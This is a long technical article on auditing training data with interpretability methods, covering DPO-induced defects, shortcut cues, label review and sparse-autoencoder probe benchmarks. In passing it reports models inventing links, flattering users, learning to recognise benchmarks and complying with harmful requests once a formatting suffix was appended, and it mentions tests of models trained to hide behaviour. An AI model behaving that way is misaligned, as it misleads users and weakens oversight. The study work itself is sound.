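The prompt-based analysis found several narrower problems. When people asked for resources on sensitive topics, the model added many more links after DPO, and manual inspection showed that nearly all were invented. According to Goodfire, the model also began to flatter users who asked nonsensical or pseudo-profound questions about physics, although its flattery on general tests hardly changed. Another group of pairs rewarded something nobody would think to test for, fan fiction in which characters relax by a pond, pass gas and kill the fish.

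The model also became better at recognising which benchmark a question came from. A model that has learned details of a benchmark may score well on it without being more capable.

These cases help explain why the two versions of the analysis differ in accuracy. A general shift in formatting affects thousands of responses and is easy to measure. Flattery about physics affects only a few prompts, so its effect on average activity is small even when the problem is real.

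### Preventing the model from learning a concept

After finding an unwanted concept, Bhalla and colleagues compare four methods meant to stop DPO from strengthening it while preserving the data's other benefits.

- Data filtering removes the pairs, or the individual tokens, that express the concept.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and removes it afterwards. The model can then produce the behaviour because the prompt asks for it, without changing its default.
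- Activation steering does the same without words, by adding a direction for the concept to the model's activations during training.
- Reward shaping subtracts a score for the concept from the reward: r′ = r − λs.

DPO has no separate reward, so the correction goes into the loss, which becomes −log σ(βΔ + λA). A is how much more the chosen response expresses the concept than the rejected one, as measured by a score such as a latent's activation. At the start of training, Δ is zero, so the gradient from a pair with A = 0 is scaled by 1 − σ(0), or 0.5. If λA is 2, the factor falls to 1 − σ(2), or 0.12, because the concept already accounts for most of the preference.

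In the first test, the researchers planted traits in Dolci by rewriting about 5% of its instruction responses and replacing about 5% of its preference pairs. The changes were meant to teach the model, for instance, to sound overconfident, formal or relentlessly cheerful. Another planted trait was mentioning goblins in unrelated answers, which the model did in about half of its responses after training. The four methods reduced these traits substantially, although removing single tokens worked less well for traits spread over a whole response.

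This test shows that the methods can remove a known trait, which is easier than finding an unknown one. The researchers had built a direction for each trait from separate examples before they intervened. Goodfire reports that its search also identified the goblins, which a word count would have found too, but it does not report how high they ranked among the other findings.

Real problems were harder to fix. Targeting one kind of formatting, such as bold text, usually reduced emojis, tables and dashes as well. Scores based on SAE latents were more selective but had a weaker effect, perhaps because each latent covered only some uses of bold text. Reward shaping and token filtering gave the best overall results for formatting.

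Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit for refusals, and the researchers dropped it. Steering the model towards refusal on the chosen responses also worked badly. After training, the refusal direction had less influence on the model, as if training had counteracted the steering. Steering on the rejected responses worked better. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests across the models without increasing refusals of harmless ones.

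All four methods mostly failed to fix the narrow problems: invented links, flattery about physics, odd fan fiction and knowledge of benchmarks. Only invented links declined by a statistically significant amount, but they stayed above their level before DPO. Filtering the fan fiction out of the preference pairs did not stop DPO from strengthening the behavior. The researchers later found a much larger group of similar stories in the instruction data, so an audit should cover both stages of training.

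Sycophancy, the general tendency to flatter and agree with users, posed a similar problem. The model was already highly sycophantic before DPO. Stronger reward shaping brought sycophancy back to roughly that level but no lower, and eventually reduced accuracy on other tasks. The preference data contained few examples of sycophancy beyond the physics questions, so there was little data for reward shaping to correct.

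### Scoring data for a known trait

SAE audits can find traits that nobody has named, but an auditor who already suspects a trait can use a simpler tool. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions in a model's activations that represent character traits. To compute one, the auditor collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't, and subtracts the mean activation of the second set from that of the first:

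v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reviews work that uses such representations to monitor and steer how fine-tuning changes a model's character. An auditor can also use them to screen data. The auditor scores each training response by how far its activations point along v, then scores the model's own responses to the same prompts in the same way. If the training responses score higher on average, fine-tuning will probably strengthen the trait, and the highest-scoring examples are the ones to read first.

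Bhalla and colleagues provide some evidence that directions computed this way can recognise a trait. They tested directions for six traits on responses to 200 new prompts, and each direction separated responses with the trait from neutral ones with an AUC between 0.97 and 1.00. But a language model had written these responses to show the trait clearly, and traits will be harder to recognise in ordinary training data. The auditor must also choose the trait in advance, so a persona vector for sycophancy would not have found the goblins.

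### Asking the untrained model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to forecast a model's behaviour without choosing a direction for each trait. They run the training examples through the untrained model, record the activations at the last token, and average them in each layer. They then add this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions:

ã = a + αh̄

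where a is the usual activation, h̄ the average over the training data, and α the strength of the addition. If the model's answers change, the researchers take this as a forecast of what fine-tuning would do. For Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, the procedure needed about a fifth to a quarter of the computing time of the fine-tuning itself.

The method is meant for data that looks harmless. Some datasets can give a model a preference for pandas, for example, without mentioning them. Wang and colleagues used datasets from which people and language models had removed every visible reference to the target of the preference. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target when asked for its favourite animal, place or leader.

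| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are close. The Reagan forecast has the right direction but misses most of the increase, and the New York City forecast has the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues call the New York result an anomaly and leave it for later work.

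Even the good forecasts may be too favourable, because the researchers tried strengths of α up to 8 and reported the best result. An auditor who has not yet trained the model cannot know which strength will give the best forecast, and the choice can change the forecast greatly. In one series of tests for Reagan, it fell from 17.6% at α = 2 to zero at α = 3, where the model's text had started to break down.

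Data that passes a screen can still produce a misaligned model. In the same study, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety raised the rate of unsafe answers to hostile prompts from 40.75% to 44.85%. The forecast rate was 52.10%.

This method gives the auditor less information to act on than an SAE audit does. It makes one forecast for the whole dataset and doesn't identify the responsible examples or a readable cause. The auditor also has to test for the right behaviour, since a test about favourite animals can't reveal a political bias. The method may work better than an SAE audit on data whose effect depends on patterns that no readable feature describes, but the study did not compare the two.

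### How far a trait spreads

Forecasting a trait from the data also requires predicting where it will appear. Tulu 3 learned the phrase "I hope it is correct" from math prompts and then used it in some coding answers. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examines this kind of spread by fine-tuning models on responses that show a trait in one domain and measuring how often it appears in others.

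Across models and training settings, the two rates often follow a simple relation:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = a + bΦ⁻¹(p_in)

where p_in is the rate of the trait in the domain of the training data and p_out the rate in another domain. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If a is −1 and b is 1, a trait that appears in 84% of responses inside the training domain appears in 50% outside it, and one that appears in 50% inside appears in 16% outside.

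The relation describes models after fine-tuning, so it can't replace an audit of the data. To estimate a and b, a developer has to fine-tune several models and measure the trait in both domains. They could do this with a few short runs before committing to a long one. They could then use the line to estimate how often the trait will appear in the other domain, if the long run follows the same relation as the short ones.

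## Confirming a suspected defect and repairing the data

An audit produces a list of flagged examples or suspicious features, some of which will be false alarms. Before changing any data, the auditor needs to know how many false alarms there are and how many defects the audit missed. For a suspected shortcut, the auditor also needs to know whether a model would use it.

### Checking flagged labels

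To check flagged labels, the auditor draws one random sample from the flagged examples and another from the rest, shuffles them together, and has people relabel them. These reviewers should not see the original label or the flag, because people who know an item was flagged tend to look for a fault in it. They need the written labelling rule and the option to answer "unsure".

Suppose an audit flags 800 of 10,000 items, and the reviewers read 200 from each group.

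| | Items | Reviewed | Wrong labels in the sample | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 480 |
| Not flagged | 9,200 | 200 | 6 (3%) | 276 |

The audit's precision is 60%, give or take 7 percentage points. Its recall, the share of all wrong labels that it found, is 480/(480 + 276), or about 63%. An auditor who reviewed only flagged items would not know that roughly 276 wrong labels remain.

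The recall estimate is much less certain than the precision. With six wrong labels in a sample of 200, the true rate among unflagged items could plausibly be from 1.4 to 6.4%, which would mean about 130 to 590 missed errors and a recall of 45 to 79%. Each unflagged item in the sample represents 46 items, while each flagged one represents only four. With 400 reviews, reading about 80 flagged and 320 unflagged items would give a better estimate of recall, but the precision would then have a margin of error of 11 points.

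Reviewers' mistakes matter most among the unflagged items. Reviewers who wrongly reject 2% of correct labels would report about four false errors in a sample of 200, which could account for most of the six. Having a second person check every reported error removes many of the false ones and takes little time because there are so few reports.

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used a similar design to check a language model that judged whether responses were harmful. They sampled 250 responses that the model had called harmful and 250 that it had called clean, and a person labelled all 500 independently. The person and the model agreed on 90.6% of them. Because the model had called half of the sample harmful, this rate can't be applied directly to data where harmful responses are rare. For example, if a model calls 80 of 1,000 responses harmful, and 5% of the other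 920 are also harmful, it misses 46 harmful responses.

### Testing whether a model relies on a cue

Relabelling can't confirm a shortcut, because the labels may all be correct. A feature's high accuracy can't confirm one either, because the feature may respond to something other than what its name suggests. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on an image network's activations to recognise 148 kinds of object, such as horses. For each object, they then collected images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from ordinary images without the object. The second horse probe could still be used to recognise horses, although its training set supposedly contained none. On average, the second probes were 74% accurate at recognising their objects, compared with 81% for the first.

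Both probes presumably use things that often appear with the object, such as fields and fences. The 74% may be somewhat too high, because the images came from Broden, and Tokas and colleagues found wrong annotations in a version of that collection. If the annotators overlooked any horses, the first probe's "mistakes" probably include them.

The most direct test of reliance is to change only the cue and see whether the predictions change. For the full-stop example, an auditor would take held-out texts, add or remove the final full stop, and average the change in the predicted probability of "AI-written". *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire's web account of Xiao and Aranguri's study, gives an example from OLMo 2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but when the request ended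 with "(no more than 50 words)", it complied 95% of the time.

An edit can also change a prediction simply because it makes the input look strange. If an auditor covers a source tag with a grey rectangle, the rectangle itself may change the prediction, so the auditor should also cover an equally large area elsewhere in the picture and compare the results. Some cues are also hard to change on their own. Changing the gender in a biography means changing names and pronouns throughout, and possibly the name of a women's college.

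A second test removes the feature from the training data and retrains the classifier. This measures how much accuracy depends on information that only the feature provides, which can differ greatly from how much the existing classifier relies on it. For example, Larson and Leach's image classifiers relied on the stamped codes but did almost as well when trained without them. Bricken and colleagues used the same kind of test on their academic-formatting latent.

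The third test evaluates the classifier on data where the cue and the label are independent. The rarest combination in the full-stop dataset, AI-written text without a final full stop, has 50 examples. Taking 50 texts from each of the four combinations gives a balanced test set of 200, on which the full-stop rule scores 50% instead of 75%. A classifier that ignores the full stop should do about as well on this set as on the original.

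All of these tests require a trained classifier, so before the main training run the auditor has to use a small stand-in.

### Professors and nurses

To measure how well a method removes an unwanted cue from a classifier, researchers use a standard benchmark built from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies that records each person's profession and gender. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the label perfectly. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

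They scored each prediction twice, once against the person's profession and once against their gender. For male professors and female nurses, the two answers coincide, so a prediction can be right on both counts. For the other half of the balanced set, the answers conflict, and every prediction is right on exactly one count. The mean of the two accuracies is therefore at most

(100% + 50%) / 2 = 75%

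Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) point out this limit in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. It applies to the mean of the gender and profession accuracies, so accuracy on profession alone can still reach 100%. A classifier that used only gender would score 100% on gender and 50% on profession. Marks and colleagues' classifier scored 87.4% on gender and 61.9% on profession, a mean of 74.7%. This mean is close to the limit, but the classifier relied mostly on gender.

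To repair it, Marks and colleagues developed a method called SHIFT, in which a person picks the latents to delete. The first step is to find the latents that affect the classifier's predictions. If a latent has activation a and the classifier's loss is m, the effect of setting the latent to zero is roughly

effect ≈ −a × ∂m/∂a

The researchers used a more accurate version that combines the gradients at ten points between a and zero. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, they found 67 relevant latents. They read the texts that activated each latent most strongly and looked at which words it made the model more likely to produce. They judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted words associated with women, and set all 55 to zero.

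| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased set | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After deleting the 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After deleting them and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After deleting 55 latents chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups. After deletion and retraining, the classifier performed about as well as one trained on balanced data, although its training data contained no labelled male nurses or female professors. Choosing latents by the researchers' judgement also worked at least as well as choosing them by their effect on gender predictions, which requires gender labels for the balanced set.

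The benchmark is easier than a real audit in one respect, because the people who judged the latents had also designed the experiment and knew that gender was the unwanted cue. Someone who did not know this might have kept some of the 55. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeats the experiment with SAEs specialised for rare concepts, and deletion again brought most of the improvement. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) extends the benchmark to three language models.

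Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human judge with a language model in order to compare SAEs automatically. They measure success as the share of the possible improvement that deletion achieves:

S = (A_after − A_before) / (A_target − A_before)

where A_target is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the desired concept. For the deletion by Marks and colleagues, S is (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. A newer type of SAE at a single place in the model did about as well as the older type at many places, with 90% accuracy against 88%.

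They also found that when two cues are perfectly correlated, the correlation does not determine which one a classifier uses. Probes trained on Pythia-70M's activations relied mostly on gender, but probes on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession, predicting profession with 86% accuracy and gender with 64%. The number of examples per training step also changed the balance. To test their SAEs on Gemma, the researchers had to reverse the task, deleting profession to improve the prediction of gender.

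### Choosing a repair

SHIFT repairs a classifier but leaves the dataset unchanged, so the next model trained on the raw texts can learn the same shortcut. An auditor can instead repair the data in several ways, each with its own risks.

| Repair | Suitable for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel | Wrong labels under a clear rule | Reviewers may share the original annotators' misreading |
| Drop | Examples that fit no class | Rare but correct examples disappear |
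| Reweight | Shortcuts with some counterexamples in the data | A few examples gain too much influence |
| Collect counterexamples | Shortcuts with few or no counterexamples | The new source may bring its own cues |
| Delete a feature | Cues that are hard to edit out of the raw data | Useful information may go with the cue |

The best way to handle wrong labels depends on the audit's precision. The next table applies several options to the 800 flagged items from the earlier example, assuming two classes.

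| Treatment of the 800 flagged items | Items left | Wrong labels left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 756 | 7.6% |
| Review all and correct the wrong ones | 10,000 | 276 | 2.8% |
| Drop all | 9,200 | 276 | 3.0% |
| Flip all labels without review | 10,000 | 596 | 6.0% |

Flipping every flagged label corrects 480 labels and makes 320 correct ones wrong, so it barely helps. If the precision were below 50%, it would make the data worse. Dropping every flagged example discards 320 correct ones, though it seems almost as good as a full review. Those 320 are unlikely to be a random selection. If 200 of them belonged to a rare class with only 400 examples, that class would lose half of its data. Dropping the skin lesions with disputed diagnoses, for example, would have removed more than half of the melanomas.

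For a shortcut, the auditor can give each combination of cue and label a weight that makes the two independent:

weight = P(cue) × P(label) / P(cue and label together)

In the full-stop dataset, AI-written texts without a final full stop get a weight of 3.5, and those with one get 0.72. Human texts get 1.63 with a full stop and 0.58 without. The full-stop rule then has a weighted accuracy of 50%, so a classifier gains nothing by learning it. But the 50 AI-written texts without a full stop now have a large influence on the result. For estimating an average, the 1,000 weighted texts give about the same precision as 677 equally weighted ones.

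Reweighting is impossible when the data has no examples of a combination, such as male nurses in the benchmark. The auditor then has to collect counterexamples or remove the cue. Even when some counterexamples exist, collecting enough of them can take a lot of work. An auditor would need 625 more AI-written texts without a final full stop to reduce the share of AI texts that end in one to 40%, the same share as among the human texts. Stripping the final punctuation and spaces from every text is much easier, but whoever uses the classifier then has to do the same to new texts.

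### Removing "glasses"

Deleting a feature seldom removes all of the targeted information and nothing else. Bhalla and colleagues, who developed SpLiCE, set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in their descriptions of celebrity portraits. A linear probe's accuracy then fell from 88 to 59% on glasses and from 89 to 85% on gender. When they classified the portraits by comparing them with text descriptions, without training a probe, accuracy fell from 88 to 69% on glasses and from 97 to 96% on gender.

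The repair removed most of the information about glasses from the probe's predictions, but it also made the probe less accurate on gender. Perhaps glasses are more common among the men in these portraits, and the probe had been using them to predict gender. If so, some of the lost accuracy came from a shortcut, and the lower score is no reason to reject the repair. The remaining information about glasses may come from related concepts that the researchers did not delete. A probe retrained on the edited descriptions could probably find more of these concepts.

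The team also tried to repair a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds by deleting "bamboo", "rainforest" and other forest-related concepts. Accuracy rose from 48% to 60% on waterbirds photographed on land, where the shortcut causes errors, and fell from 98% to 97% on landbirds on land, where the shortcut helps. A test set with only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water would have hidden the gain and made the repair look slightly harmful. The gain was modest, since the classifier still misidentified 40% of the waterbirds on land.

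Deleting features can make a bias worse. In *FIND* (2020), crowdworkers chose which features to switch off in two abusive-language classifiers. They chose 12 of 30 on average, and gender bias unexpectedly increased on both datasets. Many of the features responded to phrases that were both abusive and related to gender, so it was hard to tell whether they were relevant to the task. When one annotator switched off every feature that involved gender words, 18 on average, bias fell on three of the four measures reported. An auditor should therefore measure the bias again after each deletion, even if every deleted feature looked irrelevant.

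### Tracing a behaviour back to its training data

Sometimes the first evidence of a defect in the data is a finished model's behaviour, and the auditor has to find the training examples that caused it. Xiao and Aranguri did this for OLMo 2, which sometimes complied with harmful requests that ended in a formatting instruction. The model almost never did so before DPO (training on preference pairs), but afterwards 7.63% of its responses to such requests were harmful, measured over 100 responses to each of 120 prompts.

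They ran both the harmful responses and the earlier refusals through the model as it was before DPO, and averaged the activations over each response. Subtracting the refusals' average from that of the harmful responses gives a direction v for the behaviour, which they averaged over 150 prompts. In the same way, each preference pair has a direction d, the activations of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The score of a pair is

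score = (v · d) / (‖v‖ × ‖d‖)

A pair with a high score pushes the model towards the unwanted behaviour. The researchers ranked all 378,341 pairs, then removed the highest-ranked ones or swapped their chosen and rejected responses, and reran DPO from the start. They compared this with random selection, a gradient-based method, and a language model that rated how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. The table gives the rate of harmful responses after retraining.

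| Pairs selected by | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Activation direction | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |

With 30,000 pairs, the activation direction did best. Removing the pairs it selected cut harmful responses by 63%, and swapping them cut the rate by 78%. With only 3,000 pairs, the toxicity ratings and the gradients did better. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the activation direction, $320 with the gradients, and $500 with the toxicity ratings, not counting the work of computing the direction.

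The random rows serve as a baseline for the others. Removing random pairs changed the harmful rate by as much as one percentage point in either direction, so smaller differences between methods mean little. Swapping 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate by 35%, presumably because wrong preferences weaken whatever the model learns from DPO, including the unwanted behaviour. Part of the 78% reduction therefore doesn't depend on finding the right pairs. Swapping also reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 72.5% to about 68%, whether or not the pairs were random, while removing pairs had no clear effect.

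The number of mislabelled pairs among the 30,000 is also uncertain. Xiao and Aranguri inspected the highest-ranked ones and found harmful requests where the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. But GPT-4o had selected the chosen responses by scoring them against a rubric, so these labels may follow the rubric correctly and still be wrong for a developer who wants refusals. One of the five highest-ranked pairs concerns a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and it is debatable whether a model should write one. A blind review of a sample, as described above, would give an estimate of precision.

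The lowest harmful rate, 1.17%, came from a cruder repair. Twenty language models had written the responses, and the researchers dropped every pair containing a response from any of the four models most over-represented among the top-ranked pairs. This discarded far more data, because those four had written the chosen response in about a quarter of all pairs. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from choosing these four models without a comparison that drops four others.

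The study covers one kind of harmful behaviour in one family of models. Xiao and Aranguri applied the same approach to OLMo 3 and found prompts for harmful role-play on which DPO had raised the rate of harmful responses from 39% to 70%. This is consistent with the fictional requests that other researchers had found in Dolci, OLMo 3's preference data.

### Tracing a concept instead of a response

Influence functions are an older way to connect behaviour with training data. They estimate how some measured quantity φ would change if a training example z had slightly more weight:

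influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L(z) is the model's loss on the example, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. φ is usually the loss on one test response. The method then tends to find training examples that share words with that response, even if they have little to do with the behaviour.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the activation along a concept's direction as φ, where the direction can be an SAE latent or a persona vector. For a model's answer about violent revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. The new method pointed to groups about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression, which are closer to the "evil" trait the researchers were tracing.

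They tested the method on four datasets. Half of each was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to mathematics problems, depending on the dataset. After ranking the examples, they removed the most influential ones, retrained the model and had a language model score how evil its answers were. For Qwen2.5-7B, concept influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. A small part of the data could also cause most of the harm. Training on only the most influential part of the insecure-code data gave an evil score of about 10 out of 100, compared with about 1 for training on all of it.

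Simpler scores are much faster to compute. Measuring how far each training response points along the persona vector took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for concept influence. The screening method described earlier, which also subtracts the score of the model's own response, took 142 seconds. But the fastest method sometimes failed completely when the training data was only distantly related to the behaviour, as when the data contained mathematics mistakes and the behaviour was the evil trait. In its summary of *Concept Influence*, FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the study, recommends the slower gradient-based methods for such cases.

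The fastest method did best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the fastest method ranked safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, but an evil score of only 0.8. Learning to follow instructions well may not take much data, so training on a random 5% would help show how much the filter contributed.

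### Auditing the test set

A repair can look useless, or even harmful, if the test set has the same defect as the training data. A classifier that no longer calls tigers "tiger cats" will lose points on every test image where the old label remains. The auditor should therefore apply the same labelling rule and blind review to the test set.

For shortcuts, it is enough to compare the same features in the training and test sets. In the waterbird data, the average weight of "bamboo" in the training set is 0.0196 for landbirds and 0.0007 for waterbirds. In the test set, the weights are 0.010 and 0.008, so the test can reveal a classifier that relies on bamboo. The CIFAR-100 test would not reveal a classifier that relies on the link between women and swimwear, because Bhalla and colleagues found that link in both the training and test images.

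The choice of test labels to review can also bias the result. If reviewers reread only the examples that one classifier got wrong, every correction either raises that classifier's score or leaves it unchanged, while wrong labels that it agrees with stay in place. Reviewing a random sample avoids this bias, as does reviewing every example where any of the compared classifiers disagrees with the label. The second method still misses wrong labels that all the classifiers agree with.

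## Do interpretable features find more than black-box methods?

Most of the audits so far were case studies, in which researchers examined a dataset with one method and reported what they found. A case study can show that a method finds a defect, but not that a simpler method would have missed it.

### What a fair comparison needs

When two methods are compared, each should get the same data and the same amount of a reviewer's time. If one returns 400 suspicious features and the other returns ten written findings, the longer list is more likely to contain the right answer, but it also takes longer to review. One fair score would be the number of defects a reviewer confirms in two hours with each method.

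Real datasets are hard to use as tests because nobody has a complete list of their defects. For example, the two estimates of wrong labels in CoLA are 13% and 25%. Researchers can instead plant defects, as long as the auditors don't know what to look for, and leave some datasets untouched to count false alarms. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a similar test for models, called the auditing game, in which researchers train a model to hide some behaviour and measure how much better an auditor can uncover it with a tool than without it. It also warns that success on implanted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. The same applies to planted shortcuts, which may be cruder than real ones.

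Baselines need as much care as the new method, and a random baseline is also useful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with ones in which part of the network kept its random starting weights. On probes that used five latents, the partly random SAEs scored within 3 to 8% of the trained ones, so a good probe score is weak evidence that training has given the latents meaning.

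Methods also need separate scores for finding defects and predicting labels, because a shortcut makes the label easier to predict. If two classifiers are otherwise equal, the one that uses the full stop will score higher on held-out texts from the same source. Ranking methods by AUC on such texts therefore favors those that use shortcuts, even if nobody notices the shortcuts.

### The 113-dataset benchmark

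In the largest comparison, which measured prediction, Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes against five methods that use the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the activations' main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees), and a small neural network. They tried ten settings for each of these five methods and chose among them using validation data.

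No single method wins on every dataset, so the team asked what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes as an extra option. For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest validation AUC, once from the baselines alone and once from the baselines plus SAE probes. The gain is

gain = test AUC of the pick with SAE probes available − test AUC of the pick without them

Suppose, with invented numbers, that logistic regression has a validation AUC of 0.91 and a test AUC of 0.90, while an SAE probe has a validation AUC of 0.92 and a test AUC of 0.89. A practitioner choosing by validation AUC would pick the SAE probe and get a test AUC 0.01 lower than with logistic regression. Choosing by test AUC would hide such losses and favour whichever kind of method has the most variants.

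With up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, the rule picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The team had expected SAE probes to do better when data was scarce or one class was rare, because a probe on a few meaningful latents should overfit less. They tried 20 training-set sizes, starting from two examples, and 19 class balances. The rule picked SAE probes on up to 40 datasets in these conditions, but no condition showed a meaningful average gain. Some of those picks are weak evidence for SAE probes, because several methods often had a perfect validation AUC on tiny training sets, and the team gave ties to the SAE probe.

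As described earlier, SAE probes had no average advantage under label noise either. The team also compared an SAE probe with logistic regression on eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language. The SAE probe often generalized worse.

Several of the 113 datasets have suspected shortcuts, such as the length of the news items, which a latent separated into short and long. The benchmark counts a probe that uses such a shortcut as a success, so an auditor can't use its results to judge which method would have exposed the shortcut.

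### Newer autoencoders

SAEs developed since the benchmark came out in early 2025 have not changed the result much. In the original study, which tested eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced a design that beat the available alternatives on another probing benchmark, from the SAEBench suite, but improved on them only marginally on the original study's 113 datasets.

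The benchmark might miss a small improvement. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the measures used to compare SAEs and found this style of probing test the most reliable, although it still had difficulty distinguishing variants of the same design. It also found that Spurious Correlation Removal, the automated version of the test with professors and nurses, failed several checks at its standard settings. Chanin advises against using Spurious Correlation Removal to evaluate SAEs, so good scores on it are weaker evidence than they seemed in 2024.

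SAE probes fall behind even without the noise found in real datasets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, so every label is certain. Logistic regression recovered the features with a mean F1 of 0.974 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Peng and colleagues suggest that SAEs fall behind because an SAE can't contain more information about a text than the activations it encodes, and it usually loses some.

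### Letting the baselines pool over tokens

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE classifiers. Their SAE features took each latent's maximum over all tokens, and their baseline took the maximum of each raw dimension in the same way. That makes a weak baseline for raw activations, and Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger one with attention pooling:

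score = Σ a_t (v · x_t), where a_t = exp(q · x_t) / Σ exp(q · x_s)

Here x_t is the activation vector at token t, and the second sum runs over all tokens s of the text. The probe learns both q, which determines each token's weight, and v, which determines what the probe detects in it.

They tested the effect on a random sample of 60 datasets.

| SAE probes | Baselines | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
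| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum, chosen on validation data | Last token or attention pooling, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent advantage disappeared once the baselines could also use every token. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, but not whole numbers of wins out of 60, so some datasets may have been left out of the count. Either way, the comparison depends on a few datasets.

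Other positive results may have a similar cause, but the studies differ in more than pooling. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that studies for and against SAE classifiers also use different features, classifiers and baselines. Their results can therefore differ without contradicting each other, and no existing comparison isolates why they differ.

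### Deleting the latents that look irrelevant

Readable latents could still help if a person or a language model could delete the spurious ones to make a probe work better on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on three tasks where SAE probes had done badly on changed test texts. They removed latents step by step, following the relevance rankings from OpenAI's o1 model described earlier.

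| Task | Change in AUC on the changed texts, from eight latents to one |
|---|---|
| Detecting "living room", tested in French | +0.024 |
| Logical entailment, tested on harder examples | +0.052 |
| Recognising politicians among historical figures | −0.077 |

The minus sign in the last row is an interpretation, because the paper's main text says that the AUC "increases" by 0.077. But the same text concludes that the task needs all eight latents, and both the appendix and the caption of the results figure say that pruning failed on this task, so "increases" must be a slip. On that reading, the two gains and the loss cancel out almost exactly.

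The test also favored the method, because the instructions to o1 described how the test texts would change, which an auditor working before deployment rarely knows. Even the successful deletions recovered little of the performance the probes had lost, since deleting other latents can't make the "living room" latent respond to French.

### Finding a cue that nobody has named

None of this tests whether latents help people find defects. The benchmark's two lead researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, still consider finding defects the best case for SAEs. They found it considerably easier to check the best latent for a dataset than to build an equivalent tool for a dense probe, because public websites already have descriptions and example texts for SAE latents. They also argue that a probe on latents keeps several cues separate, while a dense probe blends them into one direction. Their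 method for reading a dense probe found the full stops, but they expect it to fail when the shortcut is only the second or third most important cue.

An auditor can partly remedy this by removing cues one at a time. After finding one, such as the full stop, they can delete it from every text and train the dense probe again to see what it relies on next. Each round takes little computing time but more of the auditor's attention, and some cues are hard to remove.

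Peng and colleagues distinguish between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones. The 113-dataset benchmark tests the latter, because the researcher supplies each concept, such as "is this person a basketball player?". Peng and colleagues also explain why an imperfect latent does less harm in discovery. If a latent for protests misses half of the headlines about protests, a detector built on it will miss them too. But someone who only wants to know whether protests predict clicks can take the idea from the latent and then label the headlines directly.

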